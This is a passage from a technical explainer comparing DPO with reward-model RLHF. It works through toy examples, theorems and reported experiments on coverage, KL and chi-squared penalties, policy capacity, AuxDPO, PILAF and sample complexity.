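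DPO's logistic loss has almost no curvature once a policy separates a pair widely. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. With DPO, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell sharply. With IPO's squared loss, the log-probabilities fell much less and quality stayed stable. By the end of training, the log-odds within a pair had changed by about 73 on average under DPO and by less than 5 under IPO.

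### Fresh answers from the policy

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons that include the missing answers. In the three-answer case, if developers sample pairs from the reference policy, 44% contain answer 3 and a different answer. If they wait to sample until the policy being trained gives answer 3 99% of the time, only 2% do. With accurate labels, pairs from either policy eventually determine answer 3's reward. But if the labels come from a reward model trained only on comparisons of answers 1 and 2, its labels for pairs with answer 3 are still guesses.

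*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares ordinary (offline) DPO with online DPO, which runs in rounds. Both first need a minimum number of samples, which depends on how well the initial policy covers good answers. Beyond that minimum, the number of samples offline DPO needs grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error, while the number of online rounds grows only with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many samples offline but only about twice as many rounds online. Each round improves the policy, which gives the next round better coverage.

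Fresh answers don't always close DPO's gap with PPO. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, four rounds of DPO with labels from a reward model reached a safety rate of 99.9%, against 99.5% for PPO, but the answers were less helpful than PPO's. Sampling once from the initial policy also isn't enough to prevent displacement. It still occurred in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, where the answers came from the models themselves.

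### A KL penalty on the policy's own samples

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's fixed pairs but also samples unlabelled answers from the current policy to measure its KL divergence from the reference. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the three-answer case, even a tiny $\lambda$ is enough to favor, among policies with the same DPO loss, the one closest to the reference. That policy is (0.469, 0.173, 0.358), with a KL of 0.073. A larger $\lambda$ also shrinks the difference between answers 1 and 2. The penalty keeps answer 3 from taking most of the probability, but it provides no information about whether answer 3 is good.

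On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO. HyPO also lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It needs sampling but no reward model or critic. HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that explicit reward models may generalise better than the implicit reward.

### Pessimism about unseen answers

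A pessimistic method gives uncertain answers the lowest reward consistent with the data. If rewards in the three-answer case lie between 0 and 1, it sets answer 3's reward to 0 and produces the policy (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). This guarantees a reward minus penalty of at least 0.453. If answer 3's reward is really 1, this value is 0.665, compared with a possible 0.763.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to provide this kind of caution in either route. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4. The developers know that A has a reward of 0.5, that either B or C has a reward of 1, and that the other two answers have a reward of 0. The answer with a reward of 1 is in fact B. If the developers draw ten pairs of answers from the reference policy, there is a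 12% chance that neither B nor C appears, in which case the fitted reward model may favour C.

With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO restricted to these two candidate rewards gives C a probability of 94%. The two-stage method gives C the same probability, even though its rewards are bounded. The expected true reward falls from 0.30 under the reference policy to 0.03.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a policy makes a rare answer common. It changes one line of DPO, replacing the implicit reward with

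$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

In the four-answer example, χPO gives C a probability of 26% and A 72%, for an expected reward of 0.36. When rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000, while χPO's limit is about 11, up to constant factors.

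χPO's guarantee depends on how well the reference policy covers a good policy $\pi^\star$, rather than every possible policy:

$$C^{\pi^\star} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is 2 for always answering A and 20 for always answering B. For a suitably tuned $\beta$, the shortfall against $\pi^\star$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}/n}$ for $n$ pairs. The proof assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy, that the policy class contains χPO's ideal policy, and that implicit rewards are bounded. The bound on implicit rewards matters in the three-answer case, where χPO's loss alone does not determine answer 3's probability either. If implicit rewards can differ by at most 1, answer 3's probability cannot exceed 0.386, slightly below the limit of 0.422 under KL.

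In tests on Reddit summaries, χPO's main benefit was stability, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues did not test PPO, so the results don't show how much of the gap between the two routes χPO closes. They also prove that the chi-squared penalty works with an explicit reward model, so pessimism could improve both routes.

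Pessimism can also work with the ordinary KL penalty, without a new divergence. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes results for this penalty in which a cautious reward estimate makes coverage of a single good policy sufficient. Without pessimism, the known guarantees require coverage of all policies or include a factor that can grow exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports upper and lower bounds for the pessimistic approach, both proportional to $1/n$. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the divergence to stop both answers in a pair from losing probability.

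Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, which may be circular, they prove that data covering a good policy are not enough for any algorithm to guarantee finding one. To know that a policy is hard to beat, developers also need data on the answers that might beat it.

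## A policy or a reward model too small for its task

In the three-answer examples so far, the policy could give the answers any probabilities. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so changing one answer's probability also changes others. Gopalan and colleagues constructed a small example in which this restriction makes DPO worse than no training, even with unlimited, accurate labels.

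A prompt has three answers with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable parameter, $t$:

$$\pi_t = \frac{1}{e^{t} + e^{-t} + 1}\,\big(e^{t},\; e^{-t},\; 1\big)$$

At $t = 0$ this is the reference policy. A positive $t$ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely, and a negative $t$ does the opposite. The log-probability of answer 3 is always halfway between those of the other two. The best unrestricted policy would make answer 1 the second most likely, because it has the second-highest reward, but no value of $t$ gives that order.

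Suppose $\beta = 10$ and labellers compare only answers 1 and 3. The true reward difference is 1 and the implicit one is $10t$, so DPO settles at $t = 0.1$. That correctly makes answer 1 more likely than answer 3, but it also makes answer 2, the best answer, less likely. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968. Other mixes of comparisons give other results:

| Pairs that labellers compare | $t$ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
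|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only 1 and 3 | 0.100 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| All, but 1 and 3 ten times as often as each other pair | 0.040 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| All equally often | −0.043 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| Only 1 and 2 | −0.050 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Only 2 and 3 | −0.200 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 1.018 | 1.009 |

DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction once labellers compare answers 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. If they compare only answers 2 and 3, DPO moves the policy in the right direction, but so far that the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

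The second row compares DPO unfairly with RLHF, because a reward model trained only on answers 1 and 3 couldn't learn the reward of answer 2 either. In the third row, every pair has unlimited labels, so an explicit reward model with one number per answer learns all the reward differences exactly, however unevenly labellers spread their comparisons. That comparison is fair, and DPO still ends up below the reference policy.

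### Why the comparison counts matter

The table follows from the projection described earlier, which Gopalan and colleagues state as Proposition 1. Let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of times labellers compare answers $y$ and $y'$, $p^*$ the true preference probability and $p_r$ the probability that a reward $r$ predicts. DPO finds

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y')\,\|\,p_r(y \succ y')\big)$$

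where $\mathcal{R}$ contains only the implicit rewards that the policy can express. In the example, $\mathcal{R}$ contains only rewards of the form $(u, -u, 0)$, plus a constant. None of them matches (1, 2, 0), so DPO must accept errors on some pairs, and it accepts them on the pairs with the lowest counts.

In RLHF, the policy's limited capacity does not affect how the reward model fits the labels. If the reward model is accurate, the reinforcement learning stage can't reduce the expected reward. The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy, so any policy with a higher expected reward minus penalty must also have a higher expected reward.

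For large $\beta$ the best policy stays close to the reference, and Gopalan and colleagues derive an approximate formula for its parameters:

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1} g, \qquad g = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y)\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the reference policy's parameters and $g$ is the gradient of the expected reward. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much changing each parameter changes the policy's probabilities. Dividing a gradient by $F$ gives a natural gradient step, whose size is measured by the change in the policy rather than the change in the parameters. In the example, $g = (1 - 2 + 0)/3 = -1/3$ and $F = 2/3$, so $t \approx -0.05$ and the expected reward is about 1.017. The formula weights answers by their probability under the reference policy and does not include the comparison counts.

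The two routes give similar results again if labellers compare pairs drawn from the reference policy and the reward differences are small. The logistic function is then nearly a straight line, and DPO's projection becomes an ordinary least-squares fit with the same weights as the natural gradient step. If all three rewards in the example were ten times smaller, DPO with equal counts would match the formula almost exactly. Gopalan and colleagues state at the outset that pairs come from the reference policy. However, a uniform reference policy would produce equal counts, which lead to an improvement in this example. The reversal therefore requires pairs from another source, which is common in practice because developers often reuse comparisons of other models' answers.

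The reversal occurs even with full coverage. The reference policy gives every answer a probability of one third, so no policy can make an answer more than three times as likely as the reference policy does, which satisfies Song and colleagues' global coverage condition. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that this condition isn't enough for DPO to find the best policy. This is consistent with the coverage theorem, which also assumes that the learned reward is close to the true one.

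### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy starts from the observation that a limited policy can't respond to every change in the reward. By the approximate formula, adding an offset $\delta(y)$ to the rewards leaves the RLHF policy unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y)\big] = 0$$

In the example, this holds for every offset that is the same for answers 1 and 2. The true reward therefore splits into a part that the policy can express and a part that doesn't affect it:

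$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0) + (1.5,\; 1.5,\; 0)$$

The first part is the implicit reward at $t = -0.05$, which is the RLHF solution. AuxDPO adds a trainable offset for each answer in the data to the DPO loss, together with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that keeps the offsets close to the condition above. For $n$ pairs the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l) + \delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{y}\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y)\Big\|^2$$

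The first sum is over pairs, and the second is over all $2n$ answers in them. With the offsets, the model can fit every label probability in the example exactly, so the comparison counts no longer affect the result.

In a simulation with 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 and 5 of each other pair, DPO reached $t = 0.40$ and AuxDPO reached −0.50. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO reached −0.43 and AuxDPO still reached −0.50. These results are for $\beta = 1$, where the approximation behind AuxDPO is no longer accurate. The exact RLHF solution is $t \approx -1.0$, with an expected reward of 1.42, compared with 1.20 for AuxDPO. AuxDPO moves the policy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the exact solution. Developers often use a $\beta$ of around 0.1, where policies can move much further from the reference, so the theory gives little reason to expect AuxDPO to match RLHF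 there.

The authors also trained three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options, and on RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs. For each benchmark they trained once on part of the benchmark itself and once on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO improved the ranking of right over wrong answers more than DPO in all twelve comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, which generated the correct answer to 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions before training, reached these scores:

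| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

None of these experiments includes RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF. AuxDPO's advantage may also have another cause. On MMLU-Pro, the correct answer is preferred in every comparison, so an offset that absorbs part of each label could help by limiting how far DPO pushes the two answers apart. AuxDPO also loses much of DPO's memory saving, using 82.4 GiB on the busiest GPUs compared with 29.4 GiB for DPO.

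### Four combinations of reward model and policy

Gopalan and colleagues assume that the reward model is adequate. Shi and colleagues assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and consider every combination of adequate and limited policies and reward models.

One of their examples shows all the main results. Answers 1 and 2 both have a reward of 1, answer 3 has a reward of 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The limited policy is the same one-parameter policy as before. The limited reward model has the matching restriction, so it must score answer 3 halfway between answers 1 and 2. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal comparison counts, each policy's value (the true expected reward minus the KL penalty) is:

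| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Adequate | Too small | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Too small | Adequate | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Too small | Too small, with the same limit | 0.667 | 0.667 |

**Both adequate.** The two routes reach the same optimum, as the equivalence theorem says.

When the policy is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it finds the best policy in the class for the true reward (Proposition 3). In the example, that policy nearly always gives one of the two good answers and almost never the other, since this is the only way to avoid answer 3. It predicts the labels badly, because it implies that labellers prefer one good answer to the other 88% of the time, when they are indifferent. Its DPO loss is 0.918, compared with 0.693 for the reference policy, so DPO stays at the reference.

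When the reward model is too small but the policy is unrestricted, DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning (Proposition 5). In the three-answer example, the reward model can't score both good answers above answer 3, and its best fit gives all three the same score. Reinforcement learning therefore leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, and its policy fits every preference probability exactly.

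**Both too small.** If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, apart from constants, RLHF and DPO perform equally well (Proposition 6), for the same reason as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. In the opening example, an explicit reward model limited to $(u, -u, 0)$ would lead to the same error as DPO, and RLHF would also end at $t = 0.1$ if labellers compared only answers 1 and 3.

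When the policy and the reward model are both too small but have different limits, either DPO or reward-model reinforcement learning can produce the better policy. Shi and colleagues prove this with further versions of the example. In one, the reward model can output only the scores 0.1, −0.1 and 0. These fit the labels slightly worse than equal scores would, yet they lead to a better policy than DPO's (a value of 0.729 versus 0.667), because the false difference between the two good answers happens to push the policy away from answer 3.

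In another version, the reward model is more flexible than the policy but overestimates the rewards, and RLHF does worse than DPO by only about 0.000005. This proves that RLHF can do worse, but gives no evidence that the gap is large.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the better route is the one with the better reward, explicit or implicit. In the case with the value of 0.729, the reward that fits the labels less well produces the better policy, so a "better" reward must mean one that is more useful for training the policy.

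### When fresh comparisons help

Online DPO changes which pairs enter the loss, and therefore the weights in the projection. The question is which pairs to sample. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, answer it by comparing the gradients of the two routes. Write $\Delta r$ for the true reward difference within a pair and $\Delta \hat r$ for the implicit one. The gradient of the RLHF objective depends on $\Delta r - \Delta\hat r$, while the gradient of the DPO loss depends on $\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(\Delta\hat r)$. When the two differences are close,

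$$\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(\Delta\hat r) \approx \sigma'(\Delta\hat r)\,(\Delta r - \Delta\hat r)$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is 0.25 for a pair with equal implicit rewards and 0.045 for a pair whose implicit rewards differ by 3. Ordinary online DPO therefore underweights pairs whose implicit rewards already differ widely. Sampling each pair in proportion to its probability under the policy times $1/\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)$ cancels the slope.

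The PILAF sampler (policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback) uses the identity $1/\sigma'(z) = 2 + e^z + e^{-z}$ to do this. Part of the time it draws both answers from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. Otherwise it draws one answer from each of two altered policies:

$$\pi^{+} \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{\hat r_\theta}, \qquad \pi^{-} \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{-\hat r_\theta}$$

The first exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the second partly undoes them. In the practical version, the sampler chooses between the two options with equal probability and alters the policy one token at a time by mixing the scores of the current and reference models. Producing a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling but requires no extra labels.

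With this sampler, Feng and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient has the same direction as the gradient of the true RLHF objective, up to a second-order error. Shi and colleagues bound the error. If true rewards span a range of 1 and the implicit reward differences are off by at most 0.1, the weight on each pair is off by at most about 5%. If rewards span a range of 4 and the differences are off by up to 1, the bound exceeds 1,400%, which is too loose to be useful.

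Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and a reward model in place of human labellers. In online DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, PILAF reached a reward of −4.88 at a KL divergence of 15.4, while ordinary sampling reached −4.96 at 21.5. When they collected comparisons in large rounds instead of at every step, PILAF matched the final reward of the other samplers with about 40% less training. The main experiments have no RLHF baseline, so they only show gains over other kinds of DPO.

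Better sampling doesn't remove the limits of a small policy. In the opening example, online DPO settles at $t \approx -0.045$ with either ordinary sampling or PILAF. This corrects the reversal caused by uneven comparison counts and comes closer to RLHF's −0.053 without reaching it.

Shi and colleagues give a case where fresh comparisons make no difference (Proposition 4). The three answers have rewards of 12, 12 and 0, $\beta$ is 1, and $t$ must lie between −2 and 2. DPO and online DPO with PILAF both stay at $t = 0$, with a value of 8, while RLHF with the true reward moves $t$ to one of its limits and reaches a value of 9.9. Answers 1 and 2 are equally good according to the labels, and resampling the pairs does not change that.

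Online DPO can do better than both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward model and the policy have the same limit (Proposition 7). If the rewards change to 24, 12 and 0, ordinary DPO stops at $t \approx 0.76$, because a larger $t$ would fit the comparisons between answers 2 and 3 even worse. RLHF with the equally limited reward model stops at the same point. In online DPO, answer 2 becomes rarer as $t$ rises, and so do the comparisons that keep $t$ low. The policy reaches the limit of $t = 2$, and its value rises from 15.6 to 20.3.

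Part of this advantage comes from the fresh labels rather than from DPO. The theorem compares online DPO with a reward model trained only once, on answers from the reference policy, but developers can also collect new comparisons during RLHF and retrain the reward model on them.

### The GPT-2-large experiment

Shi and colleagues also tested the four combinations on a real language model, GPT-2-large (774 million parameters). They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. A second GPT-2-large, already trained to score harmlessness, served as the oracle, whose scores counted as the true reward. They then trained the policy on 10,000 prompts with online DPO and with RLHF, evaluated it on 2,000 others, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

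RLHF's adequate reward model was the oracle itself. The weak reward model was the fine-tuned model with a scoring layer added, and only that layer and the last block were trained on the dataset's safety comparisons. All layers of the adequate policy could be trained, while the first half of the weak policy's blocks were frozen.

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | All layers trainable | RLHF's advantage grew with the scale of the rewards |
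| Oracle | First half frozen | RLHF did better |
| Only last block and scoring layer trained | All layers trainable | Online DPO did better |
| Only last block and scoring layer trained | First half frozen | Online DPO did better |

In the first condition, the two methods should have the same optimal policy, but online DPO deviated more from RLHF when the rewards were scaled up, with multipliers of 0.4, 1 and 4. This difference arises in training and fits the error bound for online DPO, which grows with the range of the rewards.

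The second condition is the cleanest test of a small policy. RLHF trained on the oracle's scores, and online DPO trained on the exact preference probabilities that those scores imply. Neither used noisy labels, so the shortage of trainable layers is a plausible cause of DPO's lower result. But RLHF also did better at larger reward scales with a fully trainable policy, so some of the gap may come from training differences.

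In the last two conditions, the effect of model capacity can't be separated from the effect of information. Online DPO received the oracle's preferences on the policy's own new answers, whereas the weak reward model was trained only on a fixed set of comparisons and then had to score the new answers itself. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons might also have done worse than online DPO. The fourth condition also used a reward model that Shi and colleagues consider weaker than the policy, so it did not test the predicted tie between equally limited models.

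Two implementation details also limit what the experiment can show. For the RLHF runs, the team replaced PPO with a method that samples two answers from the current policy and trains their implicit reward difference to match the reward model's. This method has the same expected gradient direction as the RLHF objective and is more stable. For online DPO, they used ordinary sampling rather than PILAF because they considered the two almost the same at $\beta = 0.1$. Feng and colleagues found a clear difference between the samplers at that value, so PILAF might have narrowed the gap.

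### How much of this applies to larger models

A larger model can express more policies, which should make the failures of a small policy less severe. But it's hard to tell when a policy is large enough. Even the half-frozen GPT-2-large had hundreds of millions of trainable parameters, and nobody can check directly whether a given network can represent the best policy.

Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect that the policy's task is harder than the reward model's, whatever their sizes. A reward model has to score a finished answer. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it must also represent how good the answer is likely to become. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a finished answer has a reward of either 1 or 0. If the reference policy would get a reward of 1 half the time after one first token and 90% of the time after another, the values of those tokens are $\log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620$ and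 $\log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.935$. These values depend on how the reference policy tends to complete the answer as well as on the reward. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy, which could explain why developers get acceptable results from reward models much smaller than the policy.

Large models can also have small effective capacity, because developers often save memory by freezing the original weights and training only low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices. Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of each model they trained. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was large when they trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it, as one would expect if a small policy causes DPO's errors. AuxDPO also did better when they trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, so either such a model is still too limited or AuxDPO helps for other reasons.

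Shi and colleagues cite several studies of larger models, including some from the Llama family, with results that match their predictions. But they mostly decided which models counted as weak after seeing the results. For example, they attribute DPO's win over PPO in one study to a weak reward model, because it started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes through the data. The original experiment did not vary the reward model's size to test this explanation.

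The prediction about small policies is the most likely to carry over to large models, because it has a general proof, a fairly clean experiment and a mechanism that doesn't depend on model size. The size of the gap probably won't carry over, since it depends on how close the policy can get to the best one and on which pairs labellers compared. The evidence that DPO does better when the reward model is weak is less convincing for large models, because the only controlled test also gave DPO better information.

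## A two-token task and the number of comparisons each route needs

Even when both models are large enough, one route might need more comparisons than the other. Swamy and colleagues' finite-data theorems rule this out if both routes search the same reward functions and fit the labels in the same way. Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model can learn a task they constructed, with two-token answers, from far fewer comparisons than DPO. Their proof depends on a penalty they add only to the reward model's loss.

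### No difference with a linear reward

Let a vector $\psi(y)$ of $d$ numbers, called features, describe each answer, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, $\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(y)$. The matching policy is log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(y)\big)$$

Its implicit reward is also $\beta\,\theta^\top\psi(y)$, apart from a constant that cancels within each pair. For each pair, both routes therefore minimise

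$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\theta^\top(\psi(y_w)-\psi(y_l))\big)$$

This is the same function of the same $d$ weights, so any dataset gives both routes the same estimate. Error is usually measured as the squared gap between the learned and true reward differences, averaged over the compared pairs. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the best achievable error for $n$ comparisons as order $d/n$ if nothing more is known about the weights.

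### The value of a token

The log-linear policy rescales its probabilities once, over all complete answers. A language model has to do so at every token. The best policy then multiplies the reference probability of each token by $\exp(q^*/\beta)$ and rescales, where $q^*$ is the value of choosing that token:

$$q^*(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} r^*(y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the answer}\\[4pt] \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\exp\big(q^*(s\mid y_{\le t})/\beta\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

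The calculation starts at the last token and works backwards. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the first token is A or B, and the second is C or D. The answer AC has a reward of 2, AD has 0, and BC and BD both have 1. If the reference policy chooses every token with probability one half, then

$$q^*(A) = \log(0.5e^2 + 0.5) = 1.434, \qquad q^*(B) = \log e = 1$$

Under the reference policy, both first tokens lead to an average reward of 1. A is still worth more, because the trained policy can follow it with C more often than the reference policy does. The best policy starts with A 60.7% of the time.

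If the reference policy instead follows A with C only 10% of the time, the value of A drops to 0.494, and the best policy starts with A 37.6% of the time. The rewards of the four answers stay the same, so an explicit reward model would not have to change.

Swamy and colleagues had suggested that the two-stage route could have an advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy, if the reward model can learn the reward from fewer comparisons. Shi and colleagues use their task to try to prove that such cases exist.

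### A sparse reward and a dense policy

An answer in their task consists of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and its reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\big[u^\top\psi(a) + \psi_1(a,b)\big], \qquad \psi_1(a,b) = \psi_1(b) + v^\top\psi(a)$$

Here $\psi_1$ is the first feature of a vector. The weights $u$ are sparse, with only $k$ of $d$ entries nonzero, while all $d$ entries of $v$ can be nonzero. Shi and colleagues fix the second token's weights at their true values in both models, so only the first token's weights need to be learned.

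The reward model receives $\psi_1(a,b)$ as an input. This feature already contains $v^\top\psi(a)$, so the model only has to learn $u$.

The policy receives the same feature when it chooses the second token. But all the candidates for $b$ follow the same $a$, so $v^\top\psi(a)$ adds the same amount to each candidate's score and cancels when the policy rescales its probabilities. The policy has to account for it at the first token instead. If the reference policy chooses $b$ independently of $a$, the recursive formula gives

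$$q^*(a) = \beta\,(u+v)^\top\psi(a) + \text{constant}$$

With four features, for example, $u$ could be (2, 0, 0, 0) and $v$ could be (0.3, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The reward model then has one nonzero weight to learn, while the policy has four, (2.3, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

To make use of the zeros, Shi and colleagues add a sparsity penalty to the reward model's loss. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes unimportant weights to exactly zero. With it, the reward model's error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ (Theorem 10). They give a lower bound of order $d/n$ on DPO's worst-case error.

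### Where the bounds separate the routes

The table uses $d = 1{,}000$ features, of which $k = 10$ matter, and ignores all constants:

| Comparisons | Reward model, at most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | Reward model with an extra condition, at most $k\log d/n$ | DPO, at least $d/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 1.000 |
| 5,000 | 0.118 | 0.014 | 0.200 |
| 14,500 | 0.069 | 0.005 | 0.069 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.0007 | 0.010 |

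The upper bound that Shi and colleagues use for the reward model's error is below the lower bound for DPO's error only when $n$ is less than $d^2/(k\log d)$, here about 14,500. With more comparisons, the theorem no longer shows which is better. If 100 features matter instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 1,450 comparisons.

Yao and colleagues prove the faster rate for sparse rewards in general. Their result requires the features of the compared answers to be sufficiently independent. If the rate carries over to the two-token task, the bounds differ by a factor of about 14 for any number of comparisons.

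The table ignores constants, but the constant in the faster bound is about 6,800 with the values that Yao and colleagues give for the Bradley-Terry model. The table therefore shows how the errors grow or shrink, not how large they are.

The separation is narrower for the quality of the final policy. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF falls short of the best reward minus penalty by at most order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$, while DPO falls short by at least order $d/n$, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the features in the data (Theorem 11). If we ignore those factors, the bounds separate the two routes only up to about 2,400 comparisons.

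It is also unclear how sparse real rewards are. Yao and colleagues trained a scoring layer with a sparsity penalty, using the 2,048 features of Llama-3.2-1B. With 3,200 comparisons, about 7.5% of the weights, or roughly 154, stayed nonzero. If that were the true $k$, the bounds would be nearly equal, at 0.61 for the reward model and 0.64 for DPO. The penalty raised accuracy by at least 3% when they trained only the scoring layer, and by 0.9% when they trained the whole model. They did not test DPO.

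### Is the comparison fair?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, object that the result requires unusual reward models and an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward, and the details of the proof support this objection.

Without the penalty, both routes fit the same $d$ total weights to the same labels and learn identical reward differences, so token-by-token generation alone does not create the gap. The gap appears because the penalty favours weights of zero, which is correct for $u$ but wrong for $u+v$.

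DPO could use a similar penalty on the difference between the policy's first-token weights and $v$, which developers can read off the same features that the reward model receives. The correct difference is $u$, which has $k$ nonzero entries, so the lemma behind the reward model's bound gives DPO the same rate. The lower bound of $d/n$ therefore applies only to versions of DPO that do not use the information about $v$ in the features.

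The size of the features is also a problem. DPO's lower bound holds only if $n$ is at least a constant times $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\psi\,\Delta\psi^\top$ over the compared pairs and $\Delta\psi$ is the difference between two feature vectors. If no such difference is longer than 1, this trace is at least $d^2$. With 1,000 features, the lower bound would then apply only from around a million comparisons, far beyond the 14,500 at which the separation ends. Shi and colleagues assume a trace of order $d$, which is possible only if the vectors get longer as $d$ grows. But the constants hidden in the reward model's bound depend on that length, so they can grow too.

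The example still illustrates a plausible mechanism. Neural networks may favour simple functions even without an explicit penalty, which would help whichever route has the simpler function to learn. The theorem does not show that this happens in language models.

### From 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons

Shi and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, from 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, in an experiment with GPT-2-large and the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They used two kinds of label, one marking the better answer and one marking the safer answer. They trained either a DPO policy or an explicit reward model from the same fine-tuned model, and evaluated on another 2,000 pairs.

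All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. With both kinds of label, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell.

This is evidence that explicit reward models can need less data, but not that sparsity is the reason, because the team trained both kinds of reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Another possible cause is that implicit rewards depend more on an answer's exact wording, as Razin and colleagues argue. The team used mostly the same training settings for both methods and did not tune them extensively, so the settings may have suited one method better. The team also did not train a policy on the explicit reward model, so the experiment does not show how many comparisons RLHF needs to match a DPO policy's quality.

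### The roles of beta and of the two dimensions

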